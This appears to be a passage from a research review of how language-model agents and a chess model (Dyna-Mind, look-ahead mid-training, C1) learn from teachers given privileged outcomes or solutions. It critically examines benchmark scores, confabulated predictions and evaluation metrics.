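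A teacher that isn't shown the answer can still be given other help, such as hints about the steps. Robert and Qader report a comparison in which a smaller model learned from a larger one given different kinds of help. The student scored 63.0% on an exam benchmark when the teacher had no privileged information, 59.5% when the teacher had the final answer, and 71.3% when the teacher had hints about the steps.

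Keeping doubt in the targets helps only if the student learns when to express it. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 800 published solutions that each contained "wait" 77 times on average. Some models' AIME24 scores rose to as much as 2.6 times their original level, while others of similar size and initial accuracy became much worse. Before training, the models that got worse had assigned very low probability to words like "wait" in these solutions. A student can also memorise doubt as a style. If it writes "maybe" before every drawer, including an open one with the mug in plain view, the word doesn't show which drawers it is uncertain about.

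## Dyna-Mind: an agent trained on search trees rewritten as reasoning

If a teacher writes out its reasoning after looking inside every drawer, an agent trained on that text learns to name a drawer with unfounded confidence, but it may also learn which drawers are worth trying first. *Dyna-Mind* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on texts of this kind and measured how often they completed their tasks and how well they predicted the results of their actions. In a simulated house, these agents succeeded far more often than agents trained on another teacher's texts, but their predictions were hardly any better.

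### From a search tree to a paragraph

Yu and colleagues call their way of producing the training texts ReSim, short for "reasoning with simulations". It repeats these steps for every action in a task:

1. Starting from the current state, a language model tries out short sequences of actions in the real environment. In the house it makes 24 attempts of up to two actions, and in Sokoban 16 attempts of up to five.
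2. A second model estimates how promising the last state of each attempt is.
3. ReSim keeps the most promising attempt and a few others, up to four in all for the house and two for Sokoban.
4. A general language model, DeepSeek-V3, summarises each attempt, including what really happened, and merges the summaries into one response. This response compares the options and ends with a plan and a next action.
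5. The environment carries out that action.

The second model learns its estimates from recorded attempts. The target for a state is the share of attempts passing through it that succeeded, multiplied by 0.95 for each remaining step. If every attempt through a state succeeded and four steps remain, the target is $0.95^4$, or about 81%. These numbers appear in the finished text as a "discounted success rate", such as "around 80%".

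The student is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to write the whole response from the current observation and a few earlier steps. It then acts without a search procedure to try out actions or a second model to estimate their value. In this report's terms, each training text is a compressed trace, and its predictions are true because they came from the environment.

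### Three environments

In the Sokoban tests, the agent pushes one box to one target on a 6-by-6 grid. Its prompt contains the whole grid, so it could in principle calculate the result of any sequence of moves.

ALFWorld, the simulated house, hides much more from the agent. The agent reads text and picks actions such as "go to drawer 2" or "take mug 1". It learns what a drawer or table holds only by going there and opening it if it is closed. According to *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), ALFWorld has 3,553 training tasks of six types, set in 120 rooms. A typical task is to find an object, heat, cool or clean it, and then put it somewhere else.

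AndroidWorld is a virtual phone with 20 real apps, which the agent operates from screenshots. Yu and colleagues used 81 of its 116 task types for training and held back the other 35 for testing.

For the two text environments, Dyna-Mind compares ReSim with two other teachers, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A better teacher solves more tasks, so its student would normally train on more and harder examples. To prevent this, the students were trained only on tasks that all three teachers had solved, which left 207 runs from each teacher in Sokoban and 200 in ALFWorld. Any difference between the students must therefore come from how the teachers solved the tasks and what they wrote while doing so.

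### How the Sim Score grades a prediction

Yu and colleagues measured how accurately the agent predicted the result of its plan, using a replay check called the Sim Score. A language model extracted the chosen plan and the expected final state from the agent's response, and the plan was then run in the real environment. Given a second prompt, a language model compared the expected state with the real one and gave a score between 0 and 1. These scores were averaged over all the steps in a run. The judge was Qwen3-235B, which had no other role in the experiments.

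The score measures progress as well as accuracy, because the judge's instructions allow up to 0.3 points for correct predictions and up to 0.7 for real progress towards the goal. An agent that correctly predicts an empty drawer gets at most 0.3 for the prediction and little or nothing for progress. An agent that goes to a table because it expects a book there, and finds it, can get 0.2 or 0.3 for the prediction and 0.5 for finding the book. The points for progress depend only on the real outcome, so an agent could earn them with a false prediction or no prediction.

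The check also covers only the plan the agent chose, not the response's predictions about the rejected options. False predictions about those options could have determined the choice.

### More success, hardly better predictions

The table gives success on new tasks of the familiar kind, averaged over three runs, along with the Sim Scores.

| Agent | Sokoban success | Sokoban Sim Score | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld Sim Score |
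|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 25.8% | 0.21 | 35.4% | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.6% | 0.93 | 62.5% | 0.36 |
| ReSim, with its search | 96.4% | 1.00 | 87.7% | 1.00 |
| Student of DeepSeek-R1 | 72.5% | 0.61 | 59.4% | 0.34 |
| Student of ReSim | 71.9% | 0.62 | 78.9% | 0.37 |
| Student of ReSim, then GRPO | 79.1% | 0.62 | 87.0% | 0.38 |
| Student of ReSim, then Dyna-GRPO | 82.5% | 0.67 | 92.5% | 0.43 |

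In ALFWorld, the student trained on ReSim traces had a success rate 19.5 percentage points higher than the student trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces, but its Sim Score was only 0.03 higher. Even that difference may not reflect better predictions, because an agent that succeeds more often will usually earn more of the score's points for progress. Yu and colleagues do not report the points for correctness separately.

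Dyna-Mind assigns ReSim a score of 1.00 "by construction" rather than measuring it, since the search copies its predictions from the real environment. Under the judge's rules, an average of 1.00 would also require every plan to finish the task, which two actions in a house rarely do. The drop from 1.00 to 0.37 therefore exaggerates how much accuracy the student lost.

In one published response, the agent is in the middle of a room and has to put a book on a side table. It writes that going to the dining table "may" lead to seeing a credit card, a book, a CD player, a laptop, a pencil, three pens, a nutshell and a vase, and puts the chance of success at 80%. It also considers opening a drawer, which its prompt does not allow, and says that the next drawer holds a combination lock and a keychain. Then it goes to the dining table. A table may be a sensible place to look for a book, but nothing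 in the prompt supports details such as the three pens, so the foresight is confabulated even though the agent hedges it with "may".

The published Sokoban response, by contrast, lists the moves down, left, down and right, and gives the positions of the player and the box after each one. Each position follows from the previous one by the rules of the game. The prompt contains everything the student needs to work out these positions, though the student sometimes gets them wrong.

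The students in Sokoban had almost identical results, with 72.5% and 0.61 for DeepSeek-R1's student and 71.9% and 0.62 for ReSim's. DeepSeek-R1 can simulate this game well by itself, so a search through real outcomes had little to add. ReSim's advantage appeared only in ALFWorld, where its search uncovered facts that the other teachers could not see. This suggests that the extra success came from those facts, even though the student could not predict them accurately.

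### What Yu and colleagues conclude

Dyna-Mind concludes that ReSim's texts teach agents to simulate, and that this ability is crucial for long tasks. ReSim's student did score double the untrained model's 0.18. But DeepSeek-R1's student reached 0.34 without any training on real outcomes, so most of that rise does not depend on ReSim's search.

Yu and colleagues also report correlations within each model between success and the Sim Score. In ALFWorld these were 0.74 for ReSim's student and 0.77 for DeepSeek-R1's. The earlier paper *Dyna-Think*, whose system they use as a baseline, similarly found that better agents model the world better. However, some correlation is built into the Sim Score, because completing the task earns up to 0.7 points. Some tasks may also be easier both to predict and to complete. And a correlation across one model's runs doesn't explain why two models with nearly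 the same score differ by almost 20 points in success.

### Knowing where to look

The simplest explanation is that ReSim taught its student good search habits. A student that imitates informed teachers names each place about as often as that place turned out to be right. This helps in ordinary houses, where some objects are usually found in the same few kinds of place, but not when every drawer is equally likely. So the training that leads a student to invent the contents of a table can also give it a good amortised guess about which table to try next.

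ReSim's actions may matter as much to a student model as its written reasoning. Its search could check many places before the agent took a step, while DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 had to search the house by moving through it. All three completed the selected tasks, but ReSim's runs probably contained fewer wasted visits for the student to imitate.

Such habits work surprisingly well in ALFWorld. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote a script that visits places in a fixed order, ranked by how often they held the object in the training games. At each stop it checks only whether the object is there, and once it has the object it follows a set routine. The script completed all 134 test games in unseen rooms, in 9.7 steps on average, while the expert program that comes with ALFWorld completed 90.3%.

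They also tested an agent trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model as Dyna-Mind's student, but with a different method. It completed 91.8% of the games normally and 74.6% with every observation blanked out. The agent could still read the list of permitted actions, which includes "take bowl 1" only when the bowl is there. When they also added misleading actions to the list, success fell to 23.9%. A false hint about the object's location lowered success by 26.9 points, so this agent depended heavily on where it expected the object to be.

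A high success rate in ALFWorld is therefore weak evidence that an agent simulates anything. The prompt for Dyna-Mind's student also lists the permitted actions, but the student was not among the agents tested, so these tests don't establish how it works.

Predictions can help an agent choose actions even when they are false. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026), language models imagined the result of each candidate action and then rated the candidates. This raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate over whole ALFWorld games from 81.3% to 90.3%, although only 32% of the target objects it imagined were really there. Showing the model the true results instead of having it imagine them gave 88.8%.

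That figure is still twice the 16% expected by chance, so the imagined scenes contained some knowledge of where things tend to be. When the researchers attached each imagined result to the wrong action, success fell by 14.2 points. Imagining gained the agent 9.0 points, while notes that only recalled what it had seen earlier gained it 6.0. They conclude that an imagined outcome mostly restates the model's existing assessment of an option. These models were not trained on search traces, but the same process could explain how Dyna-Mind's student benefits from a list of objects it has made up.

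### Short texts and forgiving rooms

ReSim's student writes about a twelfth as much text per step as DeepSeek-R1's. Long deliberation can distract an agent, so brevity might explain some of the ReSim student's success. Brevity alone is not enough, though, because DeepSeek-V3's student writes about as little and completed only 58.9% of ALFWorld tasks. The layout of ReSim's texts might also help, since they always compare options and commit to one.

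An agent can also recover from wrong predictions more easily in ALFWorld. If it doesn't find the book on the dining table, it can look elsewhere, whereas a wrong push in Sokoban can trap the box in a corner for good. The results fit this difference. The student's success rate was 8.8 points below its teacher's in ALFWorld, where the student's predictions were poor, and 24.5 points below in Sokoban, where they were better.

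The agent can complete games without reading the feedback closely. In a separate test, Chen and Chen took the agent that had completed most games without observations and made some of its actions fail without effect. The sensible response was to repeat the failed action, but the agent did so in only 13 of 403 cases. It usually detected the failure later, when the next action it needed was not available. It still completed 87.3% of the games, using 7.4 more steps on average.

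An experiment like the one with swapped maze traces could separate these explanations. It would train one student on ReSim's original texts and another on the same actions with the predicted outcomes swapped between tasks. If both succeeded equally often, the predictions themselves would have contributed little. Yu and colleagues compared different teachers, which changes the actions, predictions and style together. Removing predictions from a finished response would instead test whether the trained student uses them when it decides.

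### New rooms and new apps

ReSim's student kept most of its advantage on ALFWorld's test set of unseen rooms, where it completed 69.3% of tasks, compared with 54.2% for DeepSeek-R1's student and 56.7% for DeepSeek-V3's. It had not just memorised the training rooms. But objects are in similar places throughout ALFWorld, so habits about where to look also carry over to new rooms, and this test can't distinguish those habits from knowledge of the environment's dynamics.

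When Sokoban rooms grew from 6-by-6 to 8-by-8, the success rate of ReSim's student fell from 71.9% to 55.5%, and that of DeepSeek-R1's student fell from 72.5% to 57.0%. The rules are the same in larger rooms, so a student that could apply them reliably over many steps should have lost less, although larger rooms may also need longer solutions.

AndroidWorld is a harder test of generalisation because the new task types can require different procedures. Here a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model tried out the actions, GPT-4o evaluated the results and wrote the responses, and the search looked only one action ahead. ReSim itself completed 34.4% of tasks. Yu and colleagues traced its failures mainly to the Qwen model, which misinterpreted some buttons and could not recover after several mistakes.

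| AndroidWorld agent | Familiar task types | New task types |
|---|---|---|
| 7B student of the 72B model, without search | 13.1% | 8.6% |
| 7B student of ReSim | 21.1% | 10.2% |
| 32B student of ReSim | 32.8% | 15.6% |
| 32B student of ReSim, then GRPO | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| 32B student of ReSim, then Dyna-GRPO | 40.7% | 22.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student nearly matched its teacher on familiar types of task but did less than half as well on new ones. Some of this drop may be because the new types were harder. The two 7-billion-parameter students offer a fairer comparison, since both faced the same tasks. The one that learned from ReSim scored 8.0 points higher than the other on familiar types but only 1.6 points higher on new ones. Most of its gain from the search was therefore specific to the kinds of task it had trained on. Yu and colleagues give no Sim Scores for AndroidWorld, so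 it isn't clear whether the student's predictions also got worse.

### Reinforcement learning with the outcome in view

After fine-tuning, Yu and colleagues trained the student further with two forms of reinforcement learning. One of them, ordinary GRPO, gives the agent 10 points for completing a task and subtracts 0.1 for each step before that. A false prediction lowers the reward only if it delays the agent or makes it fail. In ALFWorld, GRPO raised the success rate from 78.9% to 87.0%, while the Sim Score went from 0.37 to 0.38. In Sokoban, it raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points, while the Sim Score stayed at 0.62.

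The paper's own method, Dyna-GRPO, adds true outcomes to the training. In some rounds the model writes a response, the environment carries out its plan, and the model rewrites the response in light of what happened. The model is then trained to produce the rewritten response without the true outcomes in its prompt. Compared with GRPO, this raised the Sim Score by 0.05 in both environments, to 0.67 in Sokoban and 0.43 in ALFWorld, and raised success by 3.4 and 5.5 points. These are the only results in the study where success and the Sim Score both clearly improved over a close comparison. Because of the points for progress, it is unclear how much of the higher Sim Score comes from better predictions.

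Rewriting the reasoning after seeing the outcome suits Sokoban, where the model could have calculated the outcome from the board. In ALFWorld, it reintroduces privileged information. Under the prompt, the model must include all relevant details from the feedback but write a standalone answer that does not mention the feedback. The model therefore learns to describe what is on a table as though it had worked this out in advance.

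Agents do better when they can see accurate outcomes. Without any training, GPT-4o completed 51.3% of ALFWorld tasks normally and 64.8% when it could revise each response after seeing the true outcomes. In Sokoban the increase was smaller, from 37.8% to 41.4%. ALFWorld is set in a house, where a true outcome also shows the agent a place it would otherwise have to visit.

*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) reports another case where success rose without more written simulation. On box-pushing tasks with three or four boxes, reinforcement learning raised the success rate of a model that writes out branching plans from 30.0% to 50.3%, while the number of actions it imagined per task fell from 23.6 to 21.6. The model might have imagined better sequences or become better at choosing between them, but we can't tell which from the length of the text.

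### Teaching prediction before the format

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Internalizing the Future* that a few hundred examples may be too few to teach a model to predict, and may teach it only to sound as though it can. They call this problem the "format-capability gap". They trained a 2-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine and to solve maths problems with code. Before each action, the model writes an imagined course of events, some keywords, an analysis and its confidence as a percentage.

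After fine-tuning, 99.86% of responses on search tasks followed the look-ahead format, but the average score was 37.4%, compared with 38.2% for a model that wrote no look-ahead. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B also gained almost nothing from the format.

Their remedy has three stages:

- Mid-training comes between a model's general training and its fine-tuning. The researchers took 200 billion tokens of agent runs and inserted summaries of what was to come at random points, mostly in research and maths runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the summaries after seeing how each run continued. Its instructions were to use placeholders such as "a candidate name" in place of facts that the agent had yet to find.
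- Fine-tuning on a few thousand runs then teaches the model to write its look-ahead in the fixed format.
- Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, keywords that match later events, and well-judged confidence.

The placeholders are meant to keep privileged information out of the training text, but they did not always work. In one published example, the question is about a reggae musician from Ivory Coast, and the summary names Alpha Blondy before the agent runs its first search.

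The reward for confidence is $I-(q-I)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $I$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term penalizes misjudged confidence. For a model that is right a quarter of the time, the average penalty is 0.19 if it always says 25% and 0.75 if it always says 100%. The model earns the most by stating its true chance of success, so it has an incentive to express doubt, which imitating an informed teacher doesn't provide. However, the reward covers only confidence in the final answer, so a model could judge its chances well and still invent what the next search will return.

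Average scores on seven sets of search questions give some support to the idea of teaching prediction first.

| Training | Without written look-ahead | With written look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mid-training, fine-tuning | 38.2% | 37.4% |
| Mid-training with summaries, fine-tuning | 39.9% | 41.8% |
| Ordinary mid-training, fine-tuning, GRPO | 46.1% | 47.0% |
| Mid-training with summaries, fine-tuning, GRPO | 45.2% | 49.1% |

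After the new mid-training, writing the look-ahead raised the score by 1.9 points at the fine-tuning stage and by 3.9 after GRPO. After ordinary mid-training, it lowered the score by 0.8 points at the fine-tuning stage and raised it by 0.9 after GRPO. Replacing GRPO with the special rewards brought the final score to 50.6%. The gains were smaller on maths contests, where the full method scored 29.5% and ordinary training scored 28.0% with or without the look-ahead. Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error for these averages.

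None of this shows that the model stopped inventing futures. The paper never counts how many of the model's predictions came true. Its evidence is task scores, how often responses followed the format, and a few examples. The scores could have risen because the summaries taught the model to break a question into good steps. Most of the published "futures" are plans for what the agent will do and say little about what the environment will return. A plan to search for a name and then confirm it can be useful, but it predicts almost nothing that could turn out false.

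The reward for keywords is also easy to earn without foresight, because the example keywords include "search", "answer" and "information", which would fit almost any run. Removing this reward lowered the average search score by only 0.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the improvement with an example that itself contains an unfounded prediction. The question is who threw the overalls in Mistress Murphy's chowder, a line from a comic song of the 1890s. Without the new mid-training, the model gives a direct answer with 100% confidence. With it, the model lists sensible steps and allows for ambiguous results, but it also predicts that the name will appear in TV guides and episode descriptions, and it gives its plan 90% confidence.

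Some phrases in the responses seem to come from the teacher's point of view. In another example, the fully trained model writes "The future path shows" before its first search, as if it already had access to the rest of the run. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.1, did have that access when it wrote the training texts. The model's confidence fell from 95% at the start of that task to 5% at its last answer, which was wrong. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration, but a few chosen runs can't show whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

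Other researchers have measured predictions directly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict how environments respond. The researchers found the steps in command-line tasks where the model's reasoning made an explicit prediction, and training raised the share of correct predictions from 69.9% to 78.3%. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes training that rewards predictions of the next state, with a test on 512 unseen examples from each environment. In ALFWorld, its model learned to describe what it would find without giving objects their exact numbers, which it could not have known. Counting correct predictions would have been a better test of Zhang and colleagues' claim than scores on search questions.

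### Agents with an accurate simulator

Accurate predictions help only if the agent uses them well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models from 2024 and 2025 a simulator the models could consult before acting. For four kinds of task, including Sokoban and navigation, the simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were exact.

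On average over these tasks, six of the nine models did 4 to 8 percentage points worse with the simulator. One was unchanged, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved by 1 and 2 points. GPT-5 used the simulator in only 21% of tasks. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all of them, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Average performance fell further when the researchers required every model to simulate before acting. Many models got stuck in loops or kept revising their plans without making progress.

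Qian and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves when to simulate, what to try and when to stop. The agents that benefited from true outcomes in ALFWorld had less to decide, so the findings don't necessarily conflict. GPT-4o automatically received the outcome of the plan it had just chosen. In the study of imagined results, a fixed program supplied a result for every candidate and made the model rate each one. With true results, the share of correct choices there rose by 8 to 11 percentage points.

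## C1: chess explanations written by a teacher told the solution

In chess, unlike in the simulated house, the student can see everything, so knowing the best move only saves the teacher the work of finding it. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called C1 on explanations from a teacher that was given the solution to each puzzle and told to write as though it were working the solution out.

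C1's developers hoped to get past a limit of reinforcement learning that had stopped earlier attempts. It can only strengthen good answers that a model already gives some of the time, and most language models start out very weak at chess. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), models trained with rewards for good moves levelled off far below expert play, apparently because they knew too little chess to begin with.

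### Stockfish's line in Gemini's prose

Master Distillation combines an engine that can't explain its moves with a language model that explains fluently but plays poorly. Stockfish searches each puzzle to a depth of 24 and supplies the principal variation. Gemini 3 Flash, a general language model from Google, turns this line into a paragraph.

The principal variation is only the result of Stockfish's search and leaves out every branch the engine rejected, though Tang and colleagues describe it as the engine's reasoning process. A training text for C1 is therefore a compressed trace of a single line, and anything the text adds about other moves comes from Gemini.

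Gemini's prompt contains the position, a list of the pieces and a list of the legal moves, all of which the student also gets. It also contains information that the student never sees:

- the solution and, except for mates in one, the principal variation
- the opponent's last move
- the puzzle's difficulty rating
- its tactical themes, such as a fork (an attack on two pieces at once)

The prompt tells Gemini to write as a grandmaster, in four to ten sentences, and to name the squares it discusses. Gemini should explain what the move threatens and why the opponent has no good reply. It must not mention the rating, the themes, the engine's scores or the fact that it has the solution.

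Tang and colleagues call this feigned discovery prompting. They wanted the student to learn how to find answers, and worried that a teacher asked to explain a known answer would only justify it. An explanation that follows the engine too closely only lists moves, and one that explores too freely may contain false claims. Having Gemini pretend not to know the solution is supposed to make it explain why the move works, while the engine's line keeps the explanation close to the correct moves.

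The model card for the released version, UofTCSSLab's *C1-4B*, includes a position where Black can give mate at once by moving the queen from h3 to h2. A knight on g4 and a bishop on d6 protect the queen there, and White's king has no free square. An explanation that said this would be true, and anyone could check it on the board. But it would leave out how to reject other moves, which a solver who doesn't know the answer also has to do. One such move is a bishop check on h2, which lets the king escape to h1. Tang and colleagues say that C1 explores candidate moves before it answers, but in their published prompt they ask Gemini only about the move that works.

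When the teacher writes as if it didn't know the solution, the wording no longer gives the solution away, but the solution still affects which moves the teacher discusses. The student is trained on thousands of paragraphs that go directly to the right move. Teachers that know the answer also tend to express less doubt, as the experiments with maths models showed.

### Training and scores

Tang and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model that had solved almost none of the test puzzles. They fine-tuned it on 39,609 Lichess puzzles with Gemini's explanations, aiming for 800 puzzles from each of the 50 rarest themes to cover unusual tactics. Then they applied reinforcement learning on 39,585 other puzzles, with 32 attempts at each. They rewarded an attempt only if its final move matched Stockfish's, regardless of its explanation.

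The test had 900 puzzles, 400 of them divided equally among four difficulty levels and 500 among 20 themes. A puzzle counted as solved if the model found the first move. The table gives the percentage solved and the average answer length.

| Model | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Expert | Themes | All 900 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, without the solution | 65.0 | 59.0 | 34.0 | 19.0 | 38.0 | 40.8 | 6,418 |
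| C1 after fine-tuning | 51.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 26.0 | 46.2 | 40.9 | 188 |
| C1 after reinforcement learning | 65.0 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 22.0 | 53.6 | 48.1 | 178 |

The released checkpoints score slightly differently, at 42.3% after fine-tuning and 48.3% after reinforcement learning, according to UofTCSSLab. The strongest general models in the comparison, GPT-5 (76.7%) and Gemini 3 Pro (75.4%), scored well above C1.

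Tang and colleagues emphasise that the student, C1, surpassed its teacher, Gemini. After fine-tuning, C1 solved 368 puzzles and Gemini solved 367. After reinforcement learning, C1 led by 66 puzzles, but the lead came entirely from the themed set, which resembles C1's theme-balanced training data. On the 400 puzzles graded by difficulty, Gemini solved 177 and C1 solved 165. Gemini also worked alone in this comparison, whereas it had Stockfish's solutions when it wrote the training texts. C1 is far weaker than Gemini with those solutions.

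C1's short answers are impressive, since Gemini used about 36 times as many tokens and did slightly worse. Tang and colleagues compare C1's brevity to the way people solve puzzles, by recognising a pattern and calculating a little. We would also expect brevity if the network mostly relies on an amortised answer and writes a suitable paragraph around it. Reinforcement learning made the answers slightly shorter, so its benefit did not come from longer written calculation.

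### The suspicion about hard puzzles

Reinforcement learning improved C1's results on beginner, intermediate and advanced puzzles, but the number of expert puzzles it solved fell from 26 to 22 out of 100. Tang and colleagues suspect that the explanations of harder puzzles do not capture why the moves work, which would leave reinforcement learning with poor reasoning to build on. Similarly, reinforcement learning on only the hardest puzzles raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the balanced set.

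The suspicion is reasonable, but these scores are weak evidence for it. A drop of four puzzles could easily be chance. Hard puzzles also cause a simpler problem, because if all 32 attempts fail, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. To find out whether the explanations were the cause, someone would have to check their content. Tang and colleagues report only first-move accuracy, which they treat as a proxy for the quality of the reasoning.

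### What feigned discovery added

To save money, they tested most of their design choices with about 8,000 training puzzles and fine-tuning alone.

| Training data | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 8,000 puzzles, standard method | 20.1% |
| 8,000, without feigned discovery | 16.3% |
| 8,000, without theme hints for the teacher | 17.3% |
| 8,000, several engine lines instead of one | 17.6% |
| 8,000, random selection of puzzles | 19.3% |
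| 8,000, hard puzzles | 16.2% |
| 8,000, Gemini 3 Pro as teacher | 22.8% |
| 16,000, standard method | 29.7% |
| 39,000, standard method | 40.9% |

Tang and colleagues give 19.3% as the result for 8,000 puzzles when they discuss data size, but their table lists that figure for the random selection. The balanced selection, which they used for the other comparisons, scored 20.1%. Feigned discovery therefore added 3.8 points, or 3.0 if 19.3% is the right figure to use.

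This is a difference of 34 or 27 puzzles out of 900. Tang and colleagues give no margins of error, and the larger difference is only about two standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent samples. The prompt probably helped, but much less than doubling the number of puzzles, which added 9.6 points.

More surprisingly, the student did worse when the teacher was also given the lines for Stockfish's second and third choices, even though these bring the teacher's information closer to a real search. Tang and colleagues say that the extra lines are noise in a puzzle with only one good move. They may be right, but the result also means that C1 trained on the version with the least material for comparing moves.

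All these experiments vary how the teacher writes the explanations or which puzzles it explains. None trains the same model on the moves alone, and none swaps explanations between puzzles, as Valmeekam and colleagues did with maze searches. Without such a control, we can't tell how much of C1's accuracy comes from the explanations and how much from training on 39,000 correct moves.

### Games, ordinary positions and a judge

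In October 2026, outside researchers compared C1 with three leading general models and their own chess model, QUEEN (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026, *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*). C1 lost all 32 games it played against eight engines.

The defeats are limited evidence of how weak C1 is, because even the easiest opponent was rated 1978. A player rated 1200 would expect to score about a tenth of a point from the whole series. Bhaskar and colleagues list C1 at 514 Elo, but two stripped-down versions of QUEEN have the same rating, so 514 is probably what their method gives for a score of zero.

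Their tests on single positions are more informative. They used 1,000 tactical puzzles and 1,000 general positions from human games, and counted a move as a mistake if it reduced the expected win rate by at least 10% compared with Stockfish's choice. Separately, GPT-5.6-Sol graded explanations from 1 to 5 for structure (the moves and variations discussed) and for concepts (claims about patterns such as forks and pins).

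| Model | No mistake, puzzles | No mistake, general positions | Structure | Concepts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 89.0% | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.9% | 86.8% | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 53.5% | 73.6% | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1 | 43.2% | 38.8% | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

C1 did worse on ordinary positions than on puzzles, even though ordinary positions often have several acceptable moves, which should make mistakes easier to avoid. Every other model in the test, including QUEEN, did better on ordinary positions. C1 had trained only on positions with a winning tactic or some other single best move, and it may look for one where none exists. Leela's BT4 network had a similar problem after fine-tuning on puzzle solutions.

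C1's English is as fluent as that of the much larger models, but its explanations score 2 for concepts. On the judge's scale, this means that most of the claims about patterns are false, although a reader can still get a rough sense of the position. This is close to what memorising a style would produce. The teacher had information about which tactical theme each puzzle contained, and C1 learned to write about themes without that information.

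### Was the test fair to C1?

C1 is meant to be given a prompt that lists the pieces and the legal moves as well as the position in standard notation. Bhaskar and colleagues published the prompts they used for QUEEN and for the general models, but not the one they used for C1. The prompt for the general models contains neither list, so if they used it for C1 too, the model would have been at a disadvantage.

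The puzzle score suggests that any handicap was small. C1 avoided a mistake in 43.2% of Bhaskar and colleagues' puzzles and found the exact move in 41.3% of Tang and colleagues' 400 graded puzzles. The measures and puzzles differ slightly, but a model that couldn't read its input properly would have done much worse. Tang and colleagues never claimed that C1 could handle ordinary positions. They describe puzzles as one end of a spectrum and leave the rest to future work.

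The grade for structure is less fair, because the judge's instructions give extra weight to a final line of best play, which the other models had to supply and C1 does not write. The grades for concepts and fluency don't have this problem. However, Bhaskar and colleagues do not say whether the graded explanations were about puzzles or ordinary positions. If many were about ordinary positions, C1's explanations of puzzles may deserve more than 2.16.

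### Does the student need the explanation?

Ethan Tang, who did not work on C1, argues in *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) that models like C1 succeed mainly by matching patterns. The evidence is KinGPT, a model with only 25 million parameters that was trained from scratch on pairs of positions and best moves and writes only a move. On the 20 themes from C1's test, KinGPT found 70.3% of first moves, compared with C1's reported 53.6%.

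KinGPT had about 13.4 million training positions, roughly 170 times as many as C1 had across both stages of training. The two models also solved different samples of puzzles, and KinGPT got credit for alternative mating moves. The result shows that a model can beat C1's puzzle score without written reasoning, but not that C1's written reasoning has no effect on its answers.

By contrast, a comparison with another version of KinGPT suggests that C1's explanations may have let it learn more from each puzzle. This version trained on 54,681 positions from engine games, a number closer to C1's. On a set of mating puzzles, it found only 2.2% of the correct moves, and only 28.3% of the moves it gave were legal. But C1 also started from a pretrained language model, got a list of legal moves with every position and trained on puzzles, so the difference between C1 and this version could have other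 causes.

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* offers a closer comparison, because every student started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and received the same amount of training text. One set of texts resembled C1's in that language models received a position, a candidate move and four further half-moves of best play from an engine, then explained how the candidate would turn out. Students trained on these texts did worse than students trained on ordinary answers that the researchers had filtered for correctness. Another set described alpha-beta search in words and contained no false statements, but it was also harmful when it was the main addition, probably because it contained too few moves and evaluations among the repeated phrases.

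The two best training sets contained no prose. One gave only the best move, and the other gave a line of four to six half-moves and the resulting change in the engine's evaluation. After reinforcement learning, students trained on either set played about equally well, but only those trained on lines wrote reasoning that fit the move they chose. The useful part of the teacher's solution may therefore be the engine's line itself, which is diluted when the teacher adds prose pretending to discover it. However, the prompts in that study did not ask the teacher to pretend, and C1's ablation suggests that asking for this would have helped a little.

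C1 learned something useful about puzzles, since it solved hundreds it had not seen before. The evidence that it learned a method for finding solutions is much weaker. Its training texts rarely needed to show how to reject a tempting move, its reward did not depend on the explanation, and its judgement got worse on positions where calculation should still have worked. Most of the results would be explained if C1 had learned to recognise which moves solve puzzles without searching, and to write about those moves. C1 may still calculate short lines correctly in its text, especially in easy puzzles.

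Tests of other models also show that chess vocabulary is a poor guide to whether a move is right. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, had GPT-4.1-mini explain its moves in 200 endgame puzzles. In rook endings, it found the right move 9.2% of the time when its explanation mentioned a theme typical of such endings, and 14.3% when it didn't. Yet the explanations that mentioned a theme were more coherent, in that a model could more easily guess which move they defended when the move itself was hidden.

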